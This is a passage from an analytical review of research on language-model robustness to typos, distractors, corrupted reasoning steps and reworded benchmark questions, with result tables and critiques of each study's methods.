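To find out whether attention or content matters more, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on clean and misspelled versions of 100 GSM8K problems. They then reran the misspelled versions, replacing the attention scores, the token content or both with those from the clean run. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each replacement restored, where 100% is a full recovery and a negative figure means that accuracy fell further.

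| Model | Points lost to swapped letters | Attention restored (%) | Content restored (%) | Both restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41 | 56 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59 | −27 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164 | 21 | −50 |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse, although Mistral-7B's result could be due to chance. Restoring both attention and token content helped three of the four models. Zhu and colleagues infer that attention and content fail together, so attending to the right token doesn't help if its content is still wrong.

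This is plausible but uncertain. In normal use, a model never encounters clean attention combined with misspelled content, so the intervention itself may cause some of the harm. Restoring both attention and content nearly gives the model the original problem, so some recovery is unsurprising. For Llama-3.1-8B, restoring content alone recovered 56% of the loss, and the uncertainty is too large to tell whether also restoring attention recovered more.

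The loss also varies a lot between experiments, even for the same model and typo rate. The next table shows how many points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K with typos in 10% of the words. In the third experiment, Zhu and colleagues raised accuracy from 42% to 52% by replacing the content of about three broken tokens per problem with that of similar tokens from the clean version.

| Experiment | Problems | Wrong keys (points) | Swapped letters (points) |
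|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000 | 18 | 28 |
| Control for length | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| Replacing a few broken tokens | 100 | 38 | – |
| Restoring attention and content | 100 | – | 34 |
| Attempted repairs | 100 | 16 | 14 |

Sampling error can't explain a range from 1 to 34 points. Differences in the prompts or in the code that inserted the typos probably affected the results. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

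### Can the model recover the lost information?

If diverted attention doesn't predict the damage, it can't explain why typos lower scores more on GSM8K than on BoolQ. Zhu and colleagues argue that the damage depends on whether the model can recover the lost information from the rest of the prompt. A BoolQ passage may mention its subject several times, so one misspelled mention does little harm. But a quantity in a word problem usually appears once, and the surrounding words don't reveal what it was.

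The test used arithmetic problems from the GSM-IC dataset, each containing an irrelevant sentence. Letters were swapped either in the text needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of irrelevant text. Damage to the relevant text lowered scores by 21 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0), while damage to the irrelevant text lowered them by 2.5 (−1.2 to 6.2). Attention shifted to the broken pieces in both cases, so the shift alone was not enough to cause much harm.

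The result shows that a typo's position matters. But almost any explanation predicts that typos in an irrelevant sentence will do little damage, so the result doesn't show that recoverability matters. A sharper test would state each quantity twice and put typos in only one mention. If Zhu and colleagues are right, most of the loss in accuracy should disappear.

Their explanation does fit the large losses on PIQA. Its questions are short, so a model has little other text from which to reconstruct a damaged word. But the explanation doesn't show why wrong-key typos lower scores more on BoolQ than on GSM8K once the scores are corrected for guessing.

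### When a typo changes a number

The strongest evidence that typos destroy irreplaceable information comes from numerals. Zhu and colleagues analysed 237 cases in which a model had solved a GSM8K problem and then received the same problem with swapped letters. The answer became wrong in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a numeral and in 33% of the others. Neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped predict which answers became wrong once the researchers accounted for whether a swap hit a numeral.

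A typo that swaps digits usually produces a different number, which changes the correct answer, as when 48 becomes 84 in the problem about Natalia's clips. A scoring program that still uses the old answer will then mark a correct solution wrong.

Neither the paper nor its appendices mention leaving numerals unchanged or recalculating the answers. Zhu and colleagues do point out that the damage is irreversible, because a damaged numeral is still a valid numeral and nobody could recover the original from the altered text. That is also a reason not to count the model's answer as a mistake. The same objection applies to the test on relevant and irrelevant text, because the relevant text contains the numbers that determine the answer.

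The theory of broken tokens doesn't cover altered numerals either, even though these are the typos most likely to flip an answer. Zheng and colleagues explain that Llama-3.1's tokenizer divides numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "48" and "84" are each a single, ordinary token, and swapping the digits doesn't break up a token.

Changed numbers could also explain why swapped letters do so much more damage than wrong keys on GSM8K. Averaged over the four models, the drop in score there is 11 points larger with swapped letters, but the two kinds of typo differ by about 2 points or less on each of the other benchmarks. The gap on GSM8K would make sense if the wrong-key program changed only letters while the swapping program also moved digits. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the programs differed in this way, so this explanation is a guess.

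Even so, a third of the answers flipped when no numeral was damaged. If swaps hit a numeral in three problems out of ten, about 46% of the correct answers would flip overall. Protecting the numerals would lower this to 33% if the problems were otherwise alike, so more than two thirds of the damage would remain.

### What happens when the numbers stay intact?

Models still do worse on arithmetic problems when researchers leave the numbers unchanged, so altered numbers can't be the whole cause. Wang and Zhao kept the numbers intact in RUPBench and found large losses on GSM8K, but they averaged those losses over nine perturbations, so the results don't show the effect of typos alone.

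MulTypo, the typing-error program built by Zhao and colleagues, is more informative. It skips digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". The researchers accept that this makes the typos slightly less realistic, but they wanted to measure robustness to typos without the effect of changed values. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* used the program on GSM8K, with these accuracies:

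| Model | No typos (%) | 10% typo rate (%) | 40% typo rate (%) | 70% typo rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |

At a 10% typo rate, the models lost only 1.3 to 2.7 points, and Llama-3-8B still solved 69% of the problems at a 40% rate. But Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer version, fell to 17% when Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 20% of the words.

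An important reason for this difference is probably that MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, but it may not be the only one. MulTypo also never changes the first letter of a word, and it swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. Both restrictions may make the words easier to recognize.

Heavy typos can also remove information when the numbers are intact. When people checked 45 prompts from six benchmarks, they found the meaning and key information preserved in 88% of cases at the 10% typo rate but in only 63% at the 70% rate. Some of the performance drop at the highest rate is therefore due to lost information in the prompts rather than to the models.

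The kind of typo matters a lot for arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on both MulTypo's errors and cruder typos. At a 70% typo rate, it solved 38.8% of the maths problems with MulTypo's errors and only 12.0% with the cruder ones. On language inference, the scores were much closer, at 43.2% and 40.7%.

If the cruder program also changed numbers, we would expect a gap confined largely to arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it did. They suggest instead that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. But with real edits from Wikipedia, maths accuracy fell to 16.4%, close to the result for the crude typos. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

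### Why is the damage hard to repair?

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to undo the damage, and none worked consistently:

- A spell-checker recovered 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's loss from wrong keys on GSM8K, but made its results with swapped letters worse.
- When the model corrected the question itself, it recovered half of the loss from wrong keys on GSM8K and none of the loss from swapped letters. On BoolQ, its accuracy with wrong keys fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that it needed.
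- Having a 70-billion-parameter model correct the GSM8K problems recovered nothing.
- A program designed to find and repair damaged words restored the original word only about two thirds of the time. It didn't reliably improve accuracy for any of the four models on either GSM8K or BoolQ.
- Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters still reduced it to 70%.

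They attribute the methods' failures to the link between attention and content, since each method addresses only one of the two. But bad corrections are a simpler explanation for the failures of methods that correct spelling. Restoring a word correctly produces exactly the original tokens, which repairs both attention and content. When Zhu and colleagues supplied the original tokens, all four models recovered fully.

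No spell-checker can fix a swapped numeral, though, because nothing is misspelled.

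## Do longer chains of reasoning make the damage worse?

There is little evidence that perturbations do more harm on longer chains of reasoning, though in theory they should, because each step is another chance to go wrong. When researchers compared short and long GSM8K problems, models lost about the same amount of accuracy on both. Strong models also often correct a wrong step instead of building on it. Writing out the reasoning usually makes models more accurate, but it doesn't reliably protect them from changed input.

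### The compounding argument

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the answer is correct only if all *n* steps are. The model's accuracy is then *p*ⁿ. The next table shows how accuracy changes if a perturbation lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.97.

| Steps | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Points lost | PDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
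| 1 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 88.5 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 | 18.5 |

A perturbation that lowers accuracy by 2 points on a one-step question therefore lowers it by almost 17 points on a ten-step one. This could explain why GSM8K looks more fragile than commonsense questions that take a single inference. It is less helpful for comparing arithmetic with logic, since logic puzzles can also take many steps, as the football puzzle from LogiQA does.

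The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **Independence:** A model that misunderstands a problem may get several steps wrong together. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding ruins either every step or none, and a ten-step problem loses only 2 points, like a one-step problem.
- **No self-correction:** If the model notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which can be much closer to 1.
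- **Damage at every step:** A typo damages the question, not necessarily the reasoning that follows. If a model misreads the question with probability *d* and otherwise reasons as well as before, its accuracy is (1 − *d*)*p*ⁿ. The PDR is then *d*, however many steps there are.

The PDR should rise with the number of steps if the damage compounds, and stay flat if the damage happens only during reading. A flat PDR would therefore be evidence against compounding, but a rise would not prove it, because longer problems also tend to contain more facts that a model could misread.

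### Do losses grow with the number of steps?

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, expected perturbations to do more harm on problems with more steps. They tested 13 models on GSM8K problems with four kinds of added text:

| Added text | Example | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, filling up to 90% of the model's maximum input | 55.9 |
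| Odd instruction | "Add the name of a color before every adjective" | 8.5 |
| Harmless detail | Claire, who makes omelettes, is now a fitness enthusiast | 7.0 |
| Odd instruction and harmless detail | Both of the above | 12.9 |

Chatziveroglou and colleagues measured the number of steps in a problem by counting the sentences in its standard solution. The losses didn't rise steadily with the number of steps, and differed by only about five to ten points between short and long problems. They concluded that robustness may depend more on how a model filters information than on how long it has to reason.

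This is evidence against strong compounding, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each experiment used only 56 problems, with solutions of up to 11 steps, so the results for the longest problems come from very few questions. Random variation in a sample this small could hide a trend as large as the one in the table of *p*ⁿ values, where the loss grows by 10 points between two and eight steps.

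The irrelevant documents caused much larger losses, but often by preventing the models from answering. Models gave no usable response about 30% of the time, frequently because they got stuck repeating themselves, and Llama-3.1-8B never answered. A model that doesn't answer fails however many steps the problem has, so those losses show little about errors within a chain.

### Can models recover from a wrong step?

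Errors compound only if the model carries them forward. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 13 models unchanged GSM8K questions with corrupted beginnings of worked solutions and asked them to finish the solutions. They tested each of five kinds of corruption on 100 problems and compared the results with those for a correct beginning.

| Corruption | What changes | Average loss (points) |
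|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | An equation gets a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 |
| Changed units | A result in minutes appears in seconds | 8.6 |
| False opinion | After a correct equation, the text claims that the problem's author thinks the result is something else | 2.8 |
| Skipped steps | The text jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 |
| Extra steps | Redundant remarks appear between correct steps | 0.4 |

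The effect of a wrong calculation depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Accuracy after a correct start (%) | Accuracy after a wrong calculation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

If models never corrected themselves, nearly all the answers that followed a wrong calculation should have been wrong. Even Ministral 3B did better than that, and the strongest models recovered almost every time. GPT-5.2's accuracy after a wrong calculation was about 93% of its accuracy after a correct start. If it corrected its own mistakes at that rate, the ten-step loss in the compounding example would shrink from 17 points to about 1.4. Ministral 3B's share was about 28%, which would leave a loss of about 13 points. Compounding could therefore matter a lot for small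 models and very little for large ones.

However, this probably overstates how well models recover from their own mistakes, because some of the inserted errors were easy to spot. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash received the line 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and continued with 33. In another, GPT-4o-mini received the less obvious error 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

A misread question is even harder to repair. If a model mistakes a misspelled word for another, every later step may be valid and consistent with the misreading, so checking the calculations would not reveal the error. This may be why typos can hurt models that are good at catching arithmetic mistakes.

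Some of the other results are also less informative than they look. In the published example of extra steps, the text still contains the whole correct solution, including the answer, so it is unsurprising that models did well. Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that many questions don't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds may be marked wrong. Their solutions also had only three to ten steps, so the results may not apply to the much longer reasoning of newer models.

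### Does the damage grow inside the model?

Another kind of amplification could happen before the model writes anything. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each adjusting the numbers from the one before. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) studies whether the difference caused by a small change in the question grows from layer to layer.

One study used 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each with an original and a changed version. About half of the changed versions replaced the characters' names, and the rest rewrote numbers in another format, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". For each layer, the study estimated what the model would predict if it stopped there, and measured how far the predictions for the two versions differed.

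Their cascading amplification index (CAI) is the share of layer-to-layer steps in which the difference grows, counted from the first layer where the top predictions disagree. For example, if the differences from that layer onward were 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4, the difference would grow in three of the four steps, giving a CAI of 0.75.

| Model | Flips: new names (%) | Flips: new number format (%) | CAI when the answer flipped | CAI when it did not | AUC |
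|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.560 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped problem has a higher CAI than a randomly chosen stable one, so an AUC of 0.5 would mean the index can't tell them apart. The index does better than that, but not by much. We would expect some link between the CAI and flipping anyway, because a model that changes its answer must at some point have moved towards a different prediction.

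The index doesn't test the compounding argument because it tracks the difference across layers, and a token passes through the same number of layers whether the problem takes two steps or eight. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on the answer token and that perturbations may also affect earlier reasoning steps.

The researchers also copied internal values from the original run into the run on the changed problem, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, but in only three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The damage therefore seems to spread differently even among models of similar size.

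The flip rates look suspiciously high. They are shares of all pairs, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63% of the original problems in the number-format group. But Zhu and colleagues measured only about 40% on GSM8K for a newer version of the same model. Writing "5 dollars" for "$5" also seems unlikely to lower Qwen2.5-7B's score by 40 points, when heavy typos lowered it by only about 19 in another study. Perhaps the new format changed how the models wrote their answers and the scoring program misread some of them, although Han and colleagues don't report such a problem.

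### Do distractors make the chain longer?

A distractor can lead a model to do an unnecessary calculation, which adds a step. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the GSM-IC dataset to measure this. They took 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K and made many variants of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to each variant. One variant of a problem about how many tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides adds that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

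With the basic prompts, the models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, consistently solved at most 18% of the problems they had solved without a distractor. This standard is strict because a model fails the whole problem if it gets any variant wrong. A model with an independent 96% chance of solving each of 40 variants would get all 40 right only about 20% of the time. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information helped, as did including a distractor in the solved example.

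The next well-known test was GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark that generates new versions of grade-school problems from templates. Golsefid notes that adding one clause that only seemed relevant lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

Later work shows that distractors do much less damage to stronger models. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences with and without numbers into problems from GSM8K and AIME25, the 2025 AIME competition. They inserted from one sentence up to twice as many as the original problem contained. The table shows accuracy at this maximum. They tested only the four commercial models on AIME25.

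| Model | GSM8K: original (%) | GSM8K: no numbers (%) | GSM8K: numbers (%) | AIME25: original (%) | AIME25: no numbers (%) | AIME25: numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
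| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 90.2 | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 71.6 | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 | – | – | – |

Distractors with numbers did more harm to every model. In one problem about ruined castles in Scotland, o3 solved the castle question correctly but also totaled an unrelated payment plan and counted some paintball guns.

Numbers may not be the only reason for the difference, though. The sentences without numbers were general facts, while those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems and so read like part of the question. Some of these borrowed sentences may have changed the correct answer. If one said "She gives half of them to her brother", "she" and "them" could easily refer to the person and objects in the new problem. Sun and colleagues mention inspecting the general facts, but not the borrowed sentences. Shi and colleagues,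 who did check their distractors by hand, found that the size of the number made little difference, but that sharing more words with the problem did matter.

All four commercial models' scores fell more on AIME25 than on GSM8K. When the distractors contained numbers, scores fell 5 to 10 points on AIME25 and 3 to 4 on GSM8K. Competition problems like those in AIME25 usually need longer solutions, so the compounding argument would predict this difference. But each step is also harder, and AIME25 has only 30 problems. To separate length from difficulty, researchers would need problems with different numbers of equally easy steps.

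Golsefid's tests, from August 2026, apply a wider range of changes to 100 GSM8K problems, at five levels of increasing severity. Automatic checks reject changes that alter the numbers. The scores in the next table are accuracies that give more weight to heavily changed questions, and a perfect score is 1.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
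| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Non-essential padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Of these changes, only conflicting instructions did much harm to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant sentences harmed GPT-4o-mini even at the mildest level, while Phi-4-mini, a weaker model overall, handled them but not typos. All four models had to solve the same chains of steps, so chain length can't explain why their weaknesses differ.

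### When a familiar method no longer works

A model can also go wrong before the first calculation, by choosing a method that suits a similar problem but not this one. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two modified versions of each problem. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved by the same method, while in the hard version a small change to the text makes the original method fail.

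| Model | Original (%) | Simple change (%) | Hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple changes did little damage, but every model did much worse on the hard ones. Much of that drop must come from the added difficulty, because Huang and colleagues designed the hard problems to require more advanced mathematics. A person who understood the originals perfectly might also do worse on them.

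In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third, so the second presenter has to sit between the other two. Any of the ten people can be the second presenter, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the hard version to the original problem and answered 1/12.

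Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorized methods like this. With so few errors, the percentages are rough. The researchers suggest that such errors make up a larger share in stronger models because those models make fewer ordinary mistakes.

Some older models had apparently memorized the problems themselves. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from its test set. A simple change to the training problems cut its accuracy on them to 7%. By contrast, o1-mini was about equally accurate on both sets of original problems.

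Sun and colleagues tested for memorization by deleting the final sentence of GSM8K problems, which usually contains the question. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time. They take this as a sign of memorization or pattern matching, and they found cases where the reasoning was identical with and without the question. But the missing question is often easy to guess. If the problem about Natalia stopped after her sales for April and May, the total would be the obvious thing to calculate.

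Problems with no valid answer give clearer evidence that models follow a familiar procedure. Golsefid gave some GSM8K problems an impossible premise. The three commercial models recognized the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. The reasoning model o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini, even though it handled irrelevant sentences far better.

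### Does written-out reasoning protect the model?

Studies have found that writing more steps can make a model either more or less fragile. More steps could make it more fragile if errors compound, but the extra text also gives it a chance to work out what a misspelled word means or notice a mistake.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought on their six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used three of their most damaging changes: typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. The chain of thought reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The researchers call this a 17% reduction, but 0.41 is about 15% of 2.79, and the protection is slight either way. The main benefit was higher overall accuracy, because the chain of thought corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated the reasoning as worse when the input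 had been changed.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4. They tested it with its reasoning mode off and then set to high, where it reasons at length before answering. The table shows how many points it lost when 10% of the words had typos.

| Benchmark | Wrong keys: reasoning off | Wrong keys: reasoning on | Swapped letters: reasoning off | Swapped letters: reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
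| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

They suggest that longer reasoning carries early errors through more steps. The GSM8K results fit this explanation, but the results on the other benchmarks fit it less well. Most of the difference in the averages for wrong-key typos comes from HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose the best continuation of a passage. On PIQA, the reasoning mode made GPT-5.4 more robust to both kinds of typo.

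There were also only 100 questions per benchmark. The difference between average wrong-key losses of 9.3 and 14.7 points is roughly two standard errors, so it may be real, but its size is very uncertain. The differences on GSM8K alone could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also compared direct answers with a chain of thought for GPT-4o, and the results don't suggest that reasoning is generally harmful. Averaged over the four benchmarks, wrong keys lowered the model's score by 5.25 points with or without a chain of thought. On the three benchmarks other than GSM8K, the chain of thought reduced the average loss from 9.7 to 5.7 points. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered the score by 2 points without a chain of thought and by 20 with one. But even with swapped letters, the model solved 70% of the problems with a chain of thought and 40% without, so the chain of thought is the better choice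 for getting correct answers, even though it makes the model look much more fragile.

Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about reasoning:

- **The tasks:** Romanou and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions for this test, while Zhu and colleagues also included GSM8K, which has no answer options.
- **The typos:** Romanou and colleagues blocked typos in equations, while Zhu and colleagues may have let swapped letters alter numbers, which would penalize a model for reasoning carefully from the altered number.
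- **The kind of reasoning:** Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 for a chain of thought is different from switching on a mode that developers trained to produce long internal reasoning. The effect of one may not carry over to the other.

Other comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones are also mixed. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled most of the input with irrelevant documents, the reasoning model o1-preview lost 3.6 points and GPT-4o lost 62.5. Among small models, the reasoning model can lose more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from the same base model, but DeepSeek's version was trained on the long reasoning of a larger model. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the heaviest distractors without numbers lowered the GSM8K score of DeepSeek's version by 17 points and that of Qwen's version by only 4.

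Differences in training could account for either result. A cleaner test would run one model at several reasoning settings on the same problems, with every number protected from the changes, and compare the drops in accuracy on short and long solutions. If long reasoning spreads early errors, the gap between the settings should widen as solutions get longer.

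## Why might commonsense questions be fragile?

No single explanation accounts for all the results. Models seem to answer some commonsense questions from familiar associations, and they fail when a change to the question makes the familiar answer wrong. For typos and other changes that keep the answer the same, the explanation that best fits the results is that models lose the most accuracy when little intact text is left to indicate the right option, though no experiment has tested this directly.

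### Four explanations

The CommonsenseQA question about catching river water in an upright cup, whose answer is "waterfall", can illustrate the main candidates.

- **Missing knowledge:** The word "upright" is the cue that the water has to fall from above. If a typo makes that word unreadable, the model has nothing in the text to check its guess against.
- **Short questions:** Each detail appears once, in a single sentence. A longer text might mention the cup's position again.
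- **Word associations:** "Waterfall" goes naturally with "river" and "water", so a model could pick it without considering the cup at all. It would be right by luck, and different wording could lead it elsewhere.
- **Close options:** The wrong options include "bridge", "valley" and "pebble", which also go with rivers. Losing one detail could make a wrong option look as good as the right one.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things:

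| Explanation | What should do a lot of damage | What should do little damage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Typos in key words | Clear rewording and distractors |
| Short questions | Typos in one-sentence questions | The same typos in long passages |
| Word associations | Synonyms, and changes that make the usual answer wrong | Changes that keep the associated words and the usual answer |
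| Close options | Any loss of detail when the options are similar | The same loss when the wrong options are clearly wrong |

Mu and colleagues found that scrambled letters hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo far more on CommonsenseQA than distractors, which leave the key words intact. This result fits the first two explanations, but it comes from one older model on one dataset. Testing the other explanations would require different kinds of changes to the input.

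### Early evidence from Winograd sentences

A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things, and readers use everyday knowledge to tell which one it means. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" refers to the son. If "heavy" is changed to "weak", "he" refers to the man.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, altered 285 of these sentences in up to seven ways without changing the correct answer. They changed the tense, the number of people, their gender or the grammatical voice, added a relative clause or an adverb, or substituted synonyms and new names. They then compared language models with the majority vote of three people.

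| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Same answer before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8 | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| XLNet | 64.6 | 61.6 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 69.8 | 64.3 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa with extra training | 88.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 |
| People | 97.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Accuracy fell by about as much for people as for the models, but the models without extra training changed their answers much more often than people did. BERT changed 19% of its answers, yet its accuracy fell by only about one point because many of the changes turned wrong answers into right ones. Part of this instability must come from low ability. Guessing gets half of these questions right, and a model that scores barely above that level often favors one answer only slightly, so changed input can easily reverse its choice.

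The kind of change also mattered. RoBERTa kept its answer only 69% of the time when synonyms or new names replaced the original words, compared with 96% for people. People had the most trouble with added relative clauses and changes of voice, which make a sentence harder to follow. New names leave all the relevant knowledge and clues in place, so the models' sensitivity to them is better explained by reliance on word associations than by missing knowledge.

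Abdou and colleagues also measured association directly, using a simple program that picks whichever candidate occurs more often alongside the key words in a large body of text. The program did almost as well as the models on sentences where the association favoured the right answer, but no better than guessing on the rest. The models also did worse on the rest, while people did slightly better. But an earlier analysis found that associations favour the right answer in only about 13.5% of the original sentences, so they can't explain most of the models' correct answers.

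Sometimes BERT seemed not to use the decisive clue at all. In one pair of sentences, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, either because "she" always has good luck or because "she" always wears a red turban. The first "she" is Alice and the second is Jade, but BERT strongly favored Alice both times.

After extra training on about 40,000 similar examples, RoBERTa was roughly as stable as people, and about 2,600 examples were enough for a large improvement. The test sentences were still short and still left out the necessary knowledge, so those two features don't make commonsense questions fragile to this kind of change. They might still matter for typos, which Abdou and colleagues did not test.

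### Does rewording hurt newer models?

WinoGrande is a much larger collection in the same style, with a blank to fill in instead of a pronoun. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, reworded its 1,267 validation sentences so that the blank came at the end. Five language models generated versions, and the researchers chose the best one for each sentence, corrected 433 of them by hand and dropped 82 faulty items. They did the same with 100 of the older Winograd sentences.

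| Model | WinoGrande: original (%) | WinoGrande: reworded (%) | Winograd: original (%) | Winograd: reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 58 | 86 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 56 | 76 | 51 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |

All ten models in the main comparison lost between 6 and 12 points on WinoGrande. Guessing would score 50%, so even Llama 2 70B's 8-point loss is 29% of its margin above chance. Gemma 2 27B's results look doubtful, because it scored 66% on the original sentences but its developers had reported 83.7%.

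Gevers and colleagues suspected that models had memorized the original sentences, so they searched the training data of two older model families. The data for LLaMA 1 contained 22 of the validation sentences, but the models weren't significantly better on those. The data for Pythia contained none, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. Memorization therefore seems to explain little of the loss on WinoGrande. It may explain more of the 18 to 32 points that models lost on the older Winograd sentences, many of which have been on the web for years.

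A bigger problem is that the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original sentences, they filled in the blank with each option and compared how probable the model found the words *after* it. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big," those words are "is too big". For the reworded sentences, they compared the probabilities of the two options themselves.

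Gevers and colleagues think the second method measures understanding better and that this could explain the drop. But the second method could also be worse. The first method scores both options on the same words, whereas in the second an option could score higher because it is a common word or has fewer tokens. In either case, we can't tell from the study how much the rewording itself lowered performance. Scoring both versions by the same method would help.

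In the study, accuracy averaged over the ten models fell by 9.5 points on sentences that need physical knowledge and by 10.3 points on those that need social knowledge. If perturbations did much less harm on sentences that need physical knowledge, these losses should differ more. So PIQA's focus on physical tasks is unlikely to be the only reason models did so well on it in RUPBench.

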